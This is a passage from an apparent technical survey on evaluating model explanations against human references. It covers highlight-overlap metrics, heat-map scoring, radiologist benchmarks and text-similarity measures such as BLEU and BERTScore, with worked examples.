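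In the sentiment datasets, the highlights of young Black annotators overlapped least with those of the other groups. Highlights extracted from 16 language models mostly matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, but in one dataset they matched young white annotators better than older white annotators. In CoS-E, the groups differed little. With a gradient-based explanation method, the average F1 between models and people was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, almost a fifth of the average F1.

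That gap is large enough to matter when papers claim improvements of a few hundredths, but it is less certain that age and ethnicity cause it. The gap between the highest and lowest of six groups will be above zero even if the groups don't really differ. All 16 models are also compared with the same highlights, which come from 26 to 50 people per group in each dataset, so a few unusual annotators could shift every model's result in the same direction. In another setting, an exploratory analysis in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) found that people's reasons for believing or doubting a claim varied with gender but were not significantly associated with ethnicity or political party.

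### Whether people can explain their own answers

People could agree on an explanation and still be wrong. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, gives three arguments that researchers have been too quick to treat human explanations as ground truth.

The word "explanation" covers different things. Some explanations describe the mechanism by which the label follows from the text. Others, such as highlights, only mark evidence without showing how it supports the label. Others give a procedure, such as a rule that two people are married if the words "and his wife" appear between their names. Researchers also ask annotators for different things. Zaidan and colleagues asked only for convincing support, while a later sentiment study asked for *all* words that reflect the sentiment. For some labels there is nothing to mark, since no words in a comment show the absence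 of a personal attack.

People can also give the right answer without being able to explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say in detail why. Tan cites psychological research showing that people often report their own mental processes inaccurately. For example, people deciding on university admissions may use legitimate criteria to justify a preference based on race.

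Finally, everyday explanations are incomplete because people don't write out every step. Some explanations in e-SNLI leave out everything but the conclusion. For example, one explanation of why men at a gay pride festival are "attending a festival" reads, in full, "The men are attending the festival."

The point about self-knowledge is more damaging for some uses of a reference than for others. Anyone can check an explanation of why one sentence implies another, whatever the writer was thinking. But researchers who want to know whether a model reasons as people do need references that record how people reason, and Tan's evidence suggests that simply asking people is a poor way to get them. The problem is worse for tasks that people do badly but will still give reasons for, such as predicting which messages will become popular.

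### Testing whether explanations help a model

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, propose judging human explanations by how much they help a model to answer correctly. They train one model with explanations in its input and one without, and test them both ways. Let A(train, test) be accuracy, with "+" where the input includes explanations and "−" where it doesn't. Their measure, TREU, adds two differences:

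TREU = [A(+, +) − A(−, −)] + [A(−, +) − A(−, −)]

The first difference is the gain from explanations when a model has been trained with them, and the second is the gain when it sees them only in the test. Yao and colleagues applied the measure to five datasets and two language models, T5 and BART. ECQA has questions like those in CoS-E, but its explanations are much longer and discuss every answer option. The task in ComVE is to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. The last column below, calculated from their T5 results, gives the share of the model's errors that disappear when it is trained and tested with explanations.

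| Dataset | A(−, −), T5 | A(−, +), T5 | A(+, +), T5 | TREU, T5 | TREU, BART | Errors removed, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 | 0.483 | 97% |
| CoS-E, version 1.11 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.263 | 50% |
| CoS-E, version 1.0 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 | 0.252 | 60% |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 | −0.140 | 80% |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 | −0.164 | 58% |

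The measure ranks the datasets in the same order for both models. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is objective. They also conclude that even the CoS-E explanations, which other researchers had criticised as noisy, are useful to a model.

The negative scores for e-SNLI and ComVE are harder to interpret. They come entirely from models trained without explanations. Yao and colleagues suspect that these models had trouble with negation, since people often explain a neutral pair by saying what a sentence does not imply. TREU is also biased towards datasets on which the model does badly without explanations, because there is more room to improve. T5 gets 90.7% of e-SNLI right without explanations, so its accuracy can rise by at most 9.3 points. If the datasets are ranked by the share of errors removed instead, e-SNLI moves from fourth place to second.

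A more serious problem is that e-SNLI explanations, like those in CoS-E, often reveal the answer. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the e-SNLI label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. TREU cannot distinguish an explanation that gives a good reason from one that merely reveals the label. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that people would not necessarily find higher-scoring explanations better.

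Some human reference explanations are clearly bad. *WT5?!* (2020) quotes a CoS-E question about what a girl thinks boys have, where the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed".

### When people prefer the machine's explanation

Scoring a machine explanation by its agreement with a human one assumes that the human explanation is at least as good. Several recent comparisons cast doubt on this. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), raters compared ChatGPT's explanations of whether rumours were true with those of human experts. ChatGPT scored higher for informativeness (4.13 against 3.81) and persuasiveness (4.12 against 3.67), lower for conciseness (3.76 against 4.16), and about the same for soundness. The sample was only ten claims, but the human explanations came from experts, and crowd workers' explanations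 would probably have scored lower. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's explanations with those of crowd workers, and raters often preferred GPT-3's.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal UNcommonsense*, asked 26 graduate students to explain odd combinations of a picture and an outcome, such as a backpack on a bench and an arrest. The students' explanations averaged 2.29 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.46 for GPT-4o's. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o also scored the explanations.

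A machine explanation that is better than the reference gets a lower agreement score than one that reproduces the reference, including its gaps and mistakes. For example, if the only reference for the coconut question is the one about standing outside, a model that gives a complete argument would score higher if it made the same mistake. Agreement with the crowd can therefore track quality only while the machine's explanations are worse than the crowd's, which becomes less likely as models improve.

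However, a preference doesn't show that an explanation is better in every respect. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people tended to rate longer explanations higher (a rank correlation of 0.46), and the kind they liked most included statements about the user and the system that could not have been true. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which users sometimes preferred a model's well-written answer to a programming question even though it contained errors. So raters' preferences give us reason to distrust the references, but can't safely replace them.

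One alternative is to grade human and machine explanations by the same criteria, with neither serving as the standard. In the e-ViL benchmark, raters graded the reference explanations as well as the machine ones. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) use a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether an explanation gives a reason, whether it is concise and whether its evidence is plausible. They found that the weak explanations from language models failed mostly because they were not concise, and rarely because of word choice. Such a checklist needs no reference explanation, but someone has to apply it to every new explanation.

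### Choosing and combining references

Researchers who keep references can collect several for each case, and then have to decide how to combine them. *LiTEx* scores each machine explanation against every reference and keeps the best match. Others average over the references, or, for highlights, take a majority vote on each word. The choice can change which explanation wins. Suppose three readers explain the positive label of the film review from earlier. One marks "acting is superb", another marks "superb" and the third marks "smiling". The majority highlight is then "superb". Using the same similarity score as before (words in both highlights divided by words in either), three possible machine highlights get these scores:

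| Machine highlight | Best match | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| "acting is superb" | 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "smiling" | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Best-match scoring accepts any reason that at least one person gave, which suits cases with several valid reasons. But it gives the same credit for matching a mistaken reference, and adding references can raise the score but never lower it. BLEU has a similar problem, since a word sequence counts if it appears in any reference. *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) reports e-SNLI scores with two references and again with three, and scores are comparable only if they use the same number of references.

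Scoring by best match also ignores reasons the machine leaves out. *LiTEx* tries to measure these omissions by having a model write several explanations, placing them and the human ones on a two-dimensional map of meaning, and checking whether the human points fall inside the area enclosed by the model's points. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the list of eight kinds of reason, the share of cases with all human points inside rose from 1.9% to 10.7%, while the similarity of meaning to the best-matching reference rose only from 0.56 to 0.61. The map is a crude measure, because flattening meanings into two dimensions distorts distances, and a model that writes more varied explanations encloses more area whether or not they are good.

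Averaging reduces the influence of any one annotator, but when people give different reasons, no explanation can score 1, not even an exact copy of one of the references. A majority vote removes individual mistakes, but it also removes minority reasons. If the three readers had marked three separate phrases, the majority highlight would have been empty.

Another approach is to remove bad references before scoring. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for 500 items and then judged whether each label and explanation made sense. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), they made these judgements two months later, without knowing who had written what. This second round can separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion, which none of the scoring rules can do, but it requires four more judgements for every explanation.

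Experts should make fewer mistakes, but they are expensive, so researchers collect fewer explanations and seldom check one expert against another. DeYoung and colleagues expected the doctors who annotated clinical trial reports to agree with one another, but did not pay for a second set of annotations to check. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested whether language models judge highlights the way a legal expert does, but used only 30 court documents, too few to measure agreement reliably.

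Language models can supply reference explanations cheaply, but these don't vary in the same way as human ones. *EVADE* (2025) found that models wrote more and longer explanations than people, and argued for nearly every label, including ones few people would choose. Son and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite the students' explanations. This raised the specificity score from 2.29 to 3.63, and they used the rewritten versions as the standard for evaluating other models. But a model can score well against that standard by writing like GPT-4o.

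## Measuring overlap between highlighted words and image regions

Once researchers have chosen the references, they need a function to compare them with the machine's explanation. For highlights and heat maps, most functions count shared words or pixels. These functions are easy to compute, but they can rank the same explanations differently. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a random explanation or another person's explanation would score.

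### Counting shared words

The sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful ." has 11 tokens, including the full stop. Suppose a person marks "acting is truly wonderful" as the reason for a positive label and a model marks "truly wonderful ." Let H be the set of tokens the person marked and M the set the model marked. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the similarity score from the earlier examples, the tokens in both sets divided by the tokens in either:

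IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H| = 2/5 = 0.40

Precision is the share of the model's tokens that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's tokens that the model also marked:

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M| = 2/3  recall = |M ∩ H| / |H| = 2/4

Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

DeYoung and colleagues use both IoU and token F1 in ERASER, but they turn IoU into a yes/no decision. A machine passage counts as a match if its IoU with any human passage is above 0.5, and they calculate an F1 score, called IOU F1, from the matches. They thought that requiring an exact match would be too harsh, because one extra token rarely changes the meaning. By their rule the model's highlight is not a match and gets nothing, although its token F1 is 0.57. Other highlights of the same sentence would get these scores:

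| Machine highlight | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truly wonderful ." | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | no |
| Every token | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.36 | no |
| "acting is truly" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | yes |
| "wonderful" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | no |

For a single passage and a single reference, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always give the same ranking, and the 0.5 IoU threshold corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67. Token F1 and IOU F1 differ when a model marks scattered words. If it marks "acting" and "wonderful" but not the words between them, token F1 is 0.67, but each word is a separate passage with an IoU of 0.25, so neither counts as a match. IOU F1 therefore requires passages with roughly the right boundaries, while token F1 depends only on which words are marked.

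Neither measure accounts for how much a word matters. "Acting is truly" gets the highest score in the table even though it leaves out "wonderful", the only word of praise in the sentence. Highlighting "wonderful" alone scores lower than highlighting every word.

### Chance and the human ceiling

Marking the whole sentence gets a token F1 of 0.53, so the model's 0.57 is less impressive than it looks. The *chance baseline* is the average score of a random highlight of the same length as the model's. Three tokens drawn at random from the sentence's 11 share an average of 3 × 4/11 = 1.09 tokens with the person's four, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1.09 / (3 + 4) = 0.31.

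The *human ceiling* comes from scoring one person's highlight against other people's. If it is 0.80 for this sentence, the model's score can be placed between the two:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance) = (0.57 − 0.31) / (0.80 − 0.31) = 0.53

The model's score is a little over halfway between the baseline for random marking and the human ceiling. A highlight that covers all 11 tokens has a corrected score of 0, because there is only one way to mark every token and the chance baseline therefore equals the raw score of 0.53. Kappa has the same form, but uses perfect agreement in place of the human ceiling.

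The chance baseline can be calculated, but the ceiling must be estimated, often from two or three people. Raising the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the corrected score from 0.53 to 0.44. A majority vote that includes the person being scored, as in BoolQ and e-SNLI, inflates the ceiling and makes the model look worse. A corrected score can exceed 1 if the machine matches the references better than another person does, as Camburu and colleagues' best model did when measured by BLEU.

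### ERASER and a benchmark from 2026

ERASER puts its seven datasets into one format and applies the same measures to all of them. The scores below are for a pair of BERT models, one that learns from human highlights to select text and another that predicts the label from the selected text alone.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
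| BoolQ | 3,583 | 0.052 | 0.134 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| FEVER | 327 | 0.835 | 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 303 | 0.416 | 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 0.389 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 0.704 | 0.701 |

The scores for film reviews may be low partly because people marked phrases, while the BERT pair could select only whole sentences. Which model scores higher can also depend on the measure. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of an older model on the film reviews, and the one trained on human highlights had a higher IOU F1 (0.124 against 0.012) but a lower token F1 (0.285 against 0.322) than the one trained without them. They don't claim to have found the best measures, and they call their ranking a "results board" rather than a leaderboard.

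Researchers still use the same measures. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations for hate speech detection by token F1 and by IOU F1 with the 0.5 threshold. Its human highlights cover 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts, with three annotators per language marking the words that made a post hateful. Agreement was only moderate to substantial at first (61–80%), so the researchers gave the annotators more guidance and had them mark the posts again. Kappa then reached 0.81 for Telugu, 0.83 for Hindi and 0.85 for English. Agreement raised in this way shows that people can learn a common rule for marking, not that they independently find the same words important.

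The researchers compared their own system with three language models from 2024. Their system combines words chosen by Llama 3.1 with words whose importance it estimates from a smaller classifier's output.

| Source of the highlight | Hindi, token F1 | Hindi, IOU F1 | English, token F1 | English, IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-MuTeST with Llama 3.1 | 0.434 | 0.267 | 0.513 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o | 0.394 | 0.227 | 0.461 | 0.310 |
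| Llama 3.1 | 0.426 | 0.306 | 0.400 | 0.282 |
| Mistral | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.393 | 0.318 |

X-MuTeST has the highest token F1 in both English and Hindi, but other models have higher IOU F1 in each language. In English, Mistral has the lowest token F1 but the highest IOU F1. In Hindi, Llama 3.1 has the highest IOU F1 although it classified only 52% of the posts correctly, so for many posts the words it selected and the words people highlighted supported different labels.

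Rehman and colleagues report no chance baseline, but the average lengths allow a rough estimate. A random highlight as long as the human one has an expected token F1 equal to the share of words that people marked. Telugu posts average 6.46 words, of which people marked 3.10, so chance is about 0.48. It is about 0.17 for Hindi and 0.20 for English, where the posts are three times as long. X-MuTeST's raw score is highest for Telugu (0.623). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its scores are 0.28 for Telugu, 0.32 for Hindi and 0.39 for English, so English now ranks above Telugu.

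### Scoring heat maps

Several other measures use a heat map without first cutting it down to a highlight. Suppose the model behind the earlier highlight ranks "wonderful" first, then "truly", the full stop, "acting", "thin", the second "is" and the remaining tokens.

*Area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) combines the results of all possible cut-offs. One way to estimate it is to average the precision at the position of each token the person marked. Those tokens are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the result is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6) / 4 = 0.85. Cutting the same ranking after three tokens gave a token F1 of 0.57. AUPRC is higher when the marked words are nearer the top of the ranking, whatever their exact scores. Its chance level depends heavily on the dataset. In ERASER, random scores get 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E, so an AUPRC of 0.4 would be almost 30 times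 chance on the first and well below chance on the second. LIME does worse than random on CoS-E, with an AUPRC of 0.544.

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) averages the difference between the machine's score aᵢ and the human score hᵢ over all n words or pixels, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − hᵢ|

A lower error means closer agreement. The error falls when the model assigns the right amount of importance to each place, but it also falls when both explanations treat a place as unimportant. If marked tokens count as 1 and the rest as 0, the model's highlight has an error of 3/11 = 0.27. Marking nothing gives 4/11 = 0.36, much better than marking everything (0.64). In a photograph where the important region covers 5% of the pixels, a blank heat map has an error of only 0.05.

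*Cosine similarity* measures whether two maps put their weight in the same places, regardless of the overall size of the numbers:

cosine = Σ aᵢhᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ hᵢ²) )

The model's highlight scores 2 / (√3 × √4) = 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 for marking every token. Subtracting each map's average before the calculation fixes this problem by turning the measure into an ordinary correlation. The model then scores 0.39, and a uniform map can't be scored because it has no variation.

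*Rank correlation* compares the order of importance. With dᵢ as the difference between a word's two ranks, Spearman's version for a text without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Spearman's ρ depends on the order of every word in the list, including words that hardly matter. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) use the phrase "something the true film buff will enjoy" and rank its words "enjoy", "true", "something", "film", "buff", "will", "the". If an explanation method agrees on the top three words but reverses the other four, ρ falls to 0.64, although few people would care whether "will" matters more than "the".

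Lu and Ma had GPT-4 rank the words and used its rankings as references, after checking a sample against one researcher's rankings (correlations of 0.71 to 0.86). The explanation methods' rankings of all the words correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. But on two datasets of short texts, LIME and a method based on Shapley values (which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words) shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. Lu and Ma call this overlap significant, but the texts average only 7 to 9 words, so four words picked at random would include roughly half of GPT-4's top four.

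The *pointing game* uses only the highest point of the heat map. If that point lies inside the region that people marked, the explanation scores a hit. The final score is the share of cases that are hits. In the film sentence, "wonderful" is a hit. The size and shape of the highlighted area don't affect the score, which helps when people agree on where something is but not on its edges. The chance level for an image is the share of it that the marked region covers.

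### Masks from ten people

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, chose mean absolute error because it needs no cut-off and can use graded references. They had ten crowd workers annotate each of 1,100 images and 400 texts. For images, the workers drew around the areas that explained the named object. The ten drawings were added into one mask, where each pixel's value depends on how many workers included it. Animals' faces usually have the highest values.

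The researchers then cut every mask to the object's outline to correct for unsteady hands. This also removes anything people deliberately marked outside the object, such as the water around a boat. A model that recognises boats partly by the water will therefore have a larger error, even if the annotators would have agreed with it.

Mohseni and colleagues tested the masks on 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients in a late layer of an image network to produce a coarse heat map of the regions that supported a label. For each image, they calculated 1 − MAE twice, once against the ten-person mask and once against the plain outline, which gives every pixel of the object the same value. The two scores correlated strongly (r = 0.896), but the regression line differed significantly from the line that equal scores would form. They conclude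 that the masks contain information that the outlines lack. The difference shows that the two scores aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show which one is better.

Their second experiment gives a reason to prefer the masks. Two hundred other workers rated "how good" the AI was at explaining the object, from 1 to 10. Their ratings correlated more closely with scores based on the ten-person masks (r = 0.428) than with scores based on the outlines (r = 0.268). By the squared correlations, mask scores account for about 18% of the variation in ratings and outline scores for about 7%. If the aim is to predict what people will like, asking ten people instead of tracing the object is worth some expense, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

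Mohseni and colleagues attribute part of the gap to biases in the ratings:

- Nobody gave a heat map a rating below 3, even where both scores were under 0.3. These were images with several cats or dogs in which the heat map covered only one, and the raters may not have noticed the others.
- The raters were more critical of missing parts of the object than of marked background. The regression of error on rating had a slope of −0.306 for images where the heat map missed much of the object and −0.121 for images where it covered much background. MAE treats the two kinds of error alike.
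- A further group rated LIME explanations of the same images and gave them lower ratings than Grad-CAM's. The slope was −0.428 for LIME and −0.607 for Grad-CAM, so the same difference in rating went with a smaller difference in error for LIME. LIME marks blocky patches, whereas Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and the researchers suspect that looks affected the ratings.

The evidence about appearance is the weakest of the three, because the two methods also mark different regions. Raters who dislike omissions more than extra background may have a different standard from MAE, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the model found the whole animal.

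### Radiologists' outlines

In medicine the reference usually comes from specialists, who often disagree about boundaries. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured this disagreement in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in 668 test X-rays to provide the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings under the same instructions and also marked the most representative point of each. Their scores against the reference are the human ceiling.

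The researchers tested seven heat-map methods on networks trained only on labels, not outlines. Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121 did best overall. The researchers used an automatic threshold to turn each heat map into a region, and a different way of choosing the threshold gave similar findings. The main comparison includes only cases where the network correctly detected the condition, because the radiologists were given the correct labels and the network was not.

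| | Average IoU | Hit rate (pointing game) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse than the radiologists | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 of 10 | none |
| Average shortfall | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the worst case | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The shortfalls are relative to the radiologists' own scores and come from the preprint of July 2022. The article published that October puts the average for IoU at 24.0%. Good classification did not guarantee good overlap. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but its heat maps for these devices had an average IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357.

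Small, long or irregular findings had the lowest scores. Saporta and colleagues think Grad-CAM's low resolution may be the cause, since it produces a 14 × 14 grid that is stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. A map this coarse could not trace a thin tube, whichever reference it was compared with.

The human scores also show how much IoU depends on the task. The radiologists had an average IoU of only 0.720 even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which they agreed best, but their hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings. The two measures can contradict each other on a single X-ray. One heat map of fluid around the lungs had an IoU of 0.078 but counted as a hit, while one radiologist's annotation had an IoU of 0.682 but counted as a miss because the chosen point lay outside the reference outline. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

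Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material), with a margin of 56.1% for consolidation. But its hit rate was not significantly better on either, so its advantage was more in matching the extent of the region than its location. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that where Grad-CAM fell short, either the network or the heat-map method could be responsible.

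*MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents a chest X-ray classifier with built-in explanations, uses the evaluation code from Saporta and colleagues but includes false positives and false negatives in the IoU. An explanation can then score lower because the classifier was wrong, so these figures are not comparable with their main results.

For X-rays, a random map is also too easy a baseline, because people tend to look towards the centre of any image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) reports that one radiologist's gaze correlated at 0.632 with the average gaze of others looking at the same X-ray, and that the best heat-map method reached 0.437. After correction for this centre bias, the agreement between radiologists was only 0.028. Most of the apparent agreement therefore came from looking at the centre regardless of the patient,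 so a heat map that always marked the middle of the chest would also have shown some agreement.

### Scoring the human highlights

All these comparisons take the human explanation as the standard. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) instead tests human highlights with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which researchers normally apply to machine explanations. It uses four ERASER datasets, plus short film-review excerpts (SST) and Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks (WikiAttack).

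Human highlights often scored poorly. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the annotator marked the sentence with the date but not the one with the title. Without the title, the model's confidence fell almost to zero. In an e-SNLI example, the annotator correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as contradictory, but the model had not learned that they conflict, and it lost its confidence too. A poor score can therefore result from a flaw in the annotation or in the model. On five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest models.

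Both measures also depend on what the model predicts when it sees no text at all. Carton and colleagues correct for this with a baseline. Let m(x) again be the probability of the predicted class given the full text, and r the highlight. N is the fall in that probability when the input is empty:

N = m(x) − m(empty)

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [m(x) − m(r)] / N

normalised comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x without r)] / N

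Both results are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is now better for both. Suppose a model gives the film sentence a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and 0.86 when it sees only "acting is truly wonderful", a fall of 0.04. If the model gives an empty input 0.40, normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.04/0.50 = 0.92. If it favours "positive" by default and gives an empty input 0.80, the same fall produces 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.60, because the full sentence adds only 0.10 to the probability for an empty input.

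Normalisation made the biggest difference for comments without personal attacks, where annotators had little or nothing to mark. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" for an empty input, so these nearly empty highlights had looked highly sufficient. After normalisation, they were barely more informative than no text. In FEVER, removing the highlight had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalisation largely removed this difference, so it had come from the model's default prediction. Similar differences remained in the film reviews and MultiRC.

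Accuracy can rise even when probability falls. On MultiRC, human highlights had a sufficiency of 0.85 before normalisation (on a scale where 1 is best), yet RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the highlights alone than from the full text. The benefit of removing distracting sentences apparently outweighed the loss of information.

Carton and colleagues also deleted highlighted words at random, a few at a time, to see how quickly the scores fell. In the film reviews, SST, and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast, which suggests redundancy, with many words that are each enough to support the label. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness fell slowly, which suggests that the words support the label only in combination.

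This affects how to read an overlap score. In a film review, a machine highlight can miss most of the human highlight and still contain ample evidence for the label, so a low IoU is weak evidence of a fault. In e-SNLI, a highlight containing only "sits" and not "laying" doesn't show the contradiction, but its token F1 against a reference of those two words would be 0.67.

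## Measuring similarity between written explanations

Two people can give the same reason in almost entirely different words, and adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Suppose the reference explanation is "A man playing guitar on stage is performing music". One model writes "A man playing guitar on stage is not performing music", and another writes "He is giving a concert, since he plays an instrument for a crowd". The first contradicts the reference, and the second gives much the same reason. But the first shares 9 of its 10 words with the reference, while the second shares only 2 of its 13 ("is" and "a", counting "a" once).

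### Counting shared words and phrases

Most similarity measures for written explanations come from machine translation, summarisation and image captioning. The older ones count *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words.

BLEU is based on precision. Let pₙ be the share of the machine text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once. BLEU combines the shares for one to four words:

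BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty that lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. For the negation, the four shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7, so BLEU is 0.71. The concert explanation has no pair of consecutive words in common with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. BLEU-1, BLEU-2 and so on are versions that stop at shorter n-grams.

ROUGE comes from summarisation and has several versions. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, but papers calculate the score differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference, which gives recall. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) uses F1, which also accounts for the length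 of the machine text.

| Machine explanation | Words matched | BLEU | ROUGE-L, recall | ROUGE-L, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… is not performing music" | 9 of 10 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "He is giving a concert …" | 2 of 13 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

By recall, the negation is a perfect match, because it contains every word of the reference in the right order.

METEOR also accepts matches between word stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. It would match "plays" with "playing", which brings the concert explanation to 3 matching words out of 13. It would still not match "instrument" with "guitar", because they are not synonyms.

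*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduced a score for image captions that gives rare n-grams more weight. An n-gram's weight is its frequency in the text multiplied by log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it). The score is the cosine similarity between the two texts' lists of weights, averaged over the references and over n from 1 to 4. If "guitar" appears in the references for 10 of 1,000 images and "not" appears in the references for 300, the logarithms are 4.6 and 1.2, so adding "not" changes the score less than swapping "guitar" for another instrument would. CIDEr is meant to measure closeness to a consensus, and Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 descriptions of each image for this purpose, but explanation datasets seldom have more than three explanations per item.

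Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, argue that n-gram overlap is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for matching human judgement. The two guitar explanations illustrate both parts of this claim. SPICE converts each text into a scene graph, which lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and then calculates an F1 score over the listed items. The reference would give items such as (man), (guitar) and (man, playing, guitar). This makes word order and function words mostly irrelevant, but the list has no obvious place for "not".

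Word order can matter in an explanation. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) point out in *BERTScore* that BLEU with a small window hardly penalises swapping cause and effect. "It rained because the grass is wet" shares all seven words and four of six adjacent word pairs with "The grass is wet because it rained".

### Comparing word vectors

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words as well. Each reference word r is then paired with the most similar word c in the machine text, by cosine similarity, and the other way round:

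recall = average over reference words of max cos(r, c)

precision = average over machine words of max cos(r, c)

BERTScore's final score is usually the F1 of its precision and recall. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because it shares the words "people like" with the reference. BERTScore can give the second sentence credit for its meaning because the vectors for "foreign" and "imported" are close.

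The same method gives the negated guitar sentence too high a score. The sentence contains every word of the reference and adds only "not". If the identical words each had a similarity of 0.98 and the closest match for "not" had 0.80, precision would still be 0.96.

Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, so even unrelated sentences score high. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by pairing a million random sentences, taking their average score b, and reporting (score − b) / (1 − b). With b at 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 becomes 0.40. The correction leaves rankings unchanged. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* omits this correction and uses a different language model for the vectors, so its BERTScores can't be compared with those in papers that follow the original method.

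An alternative that needs fewer resources turns each whole text into one vector, called a sentence embedding, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Recent embeddings still handle negation badly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests a headline about polar bear research and obesity. One model scored the headline's similarity to a paraphrase at 0.82, where people had rated it 0.96, and scored its similarity to its own negation at 0.94. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result for a larger model from the same family, which scored a negated reference answer as almost as similar to the reference as a language model's actual conclusion. These are single examples, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

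### Training a measure on ratings

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained BLEURT, a model to predict the rating a person would give to a text compared with its reference. They started from BERT and trained it in two further stages.

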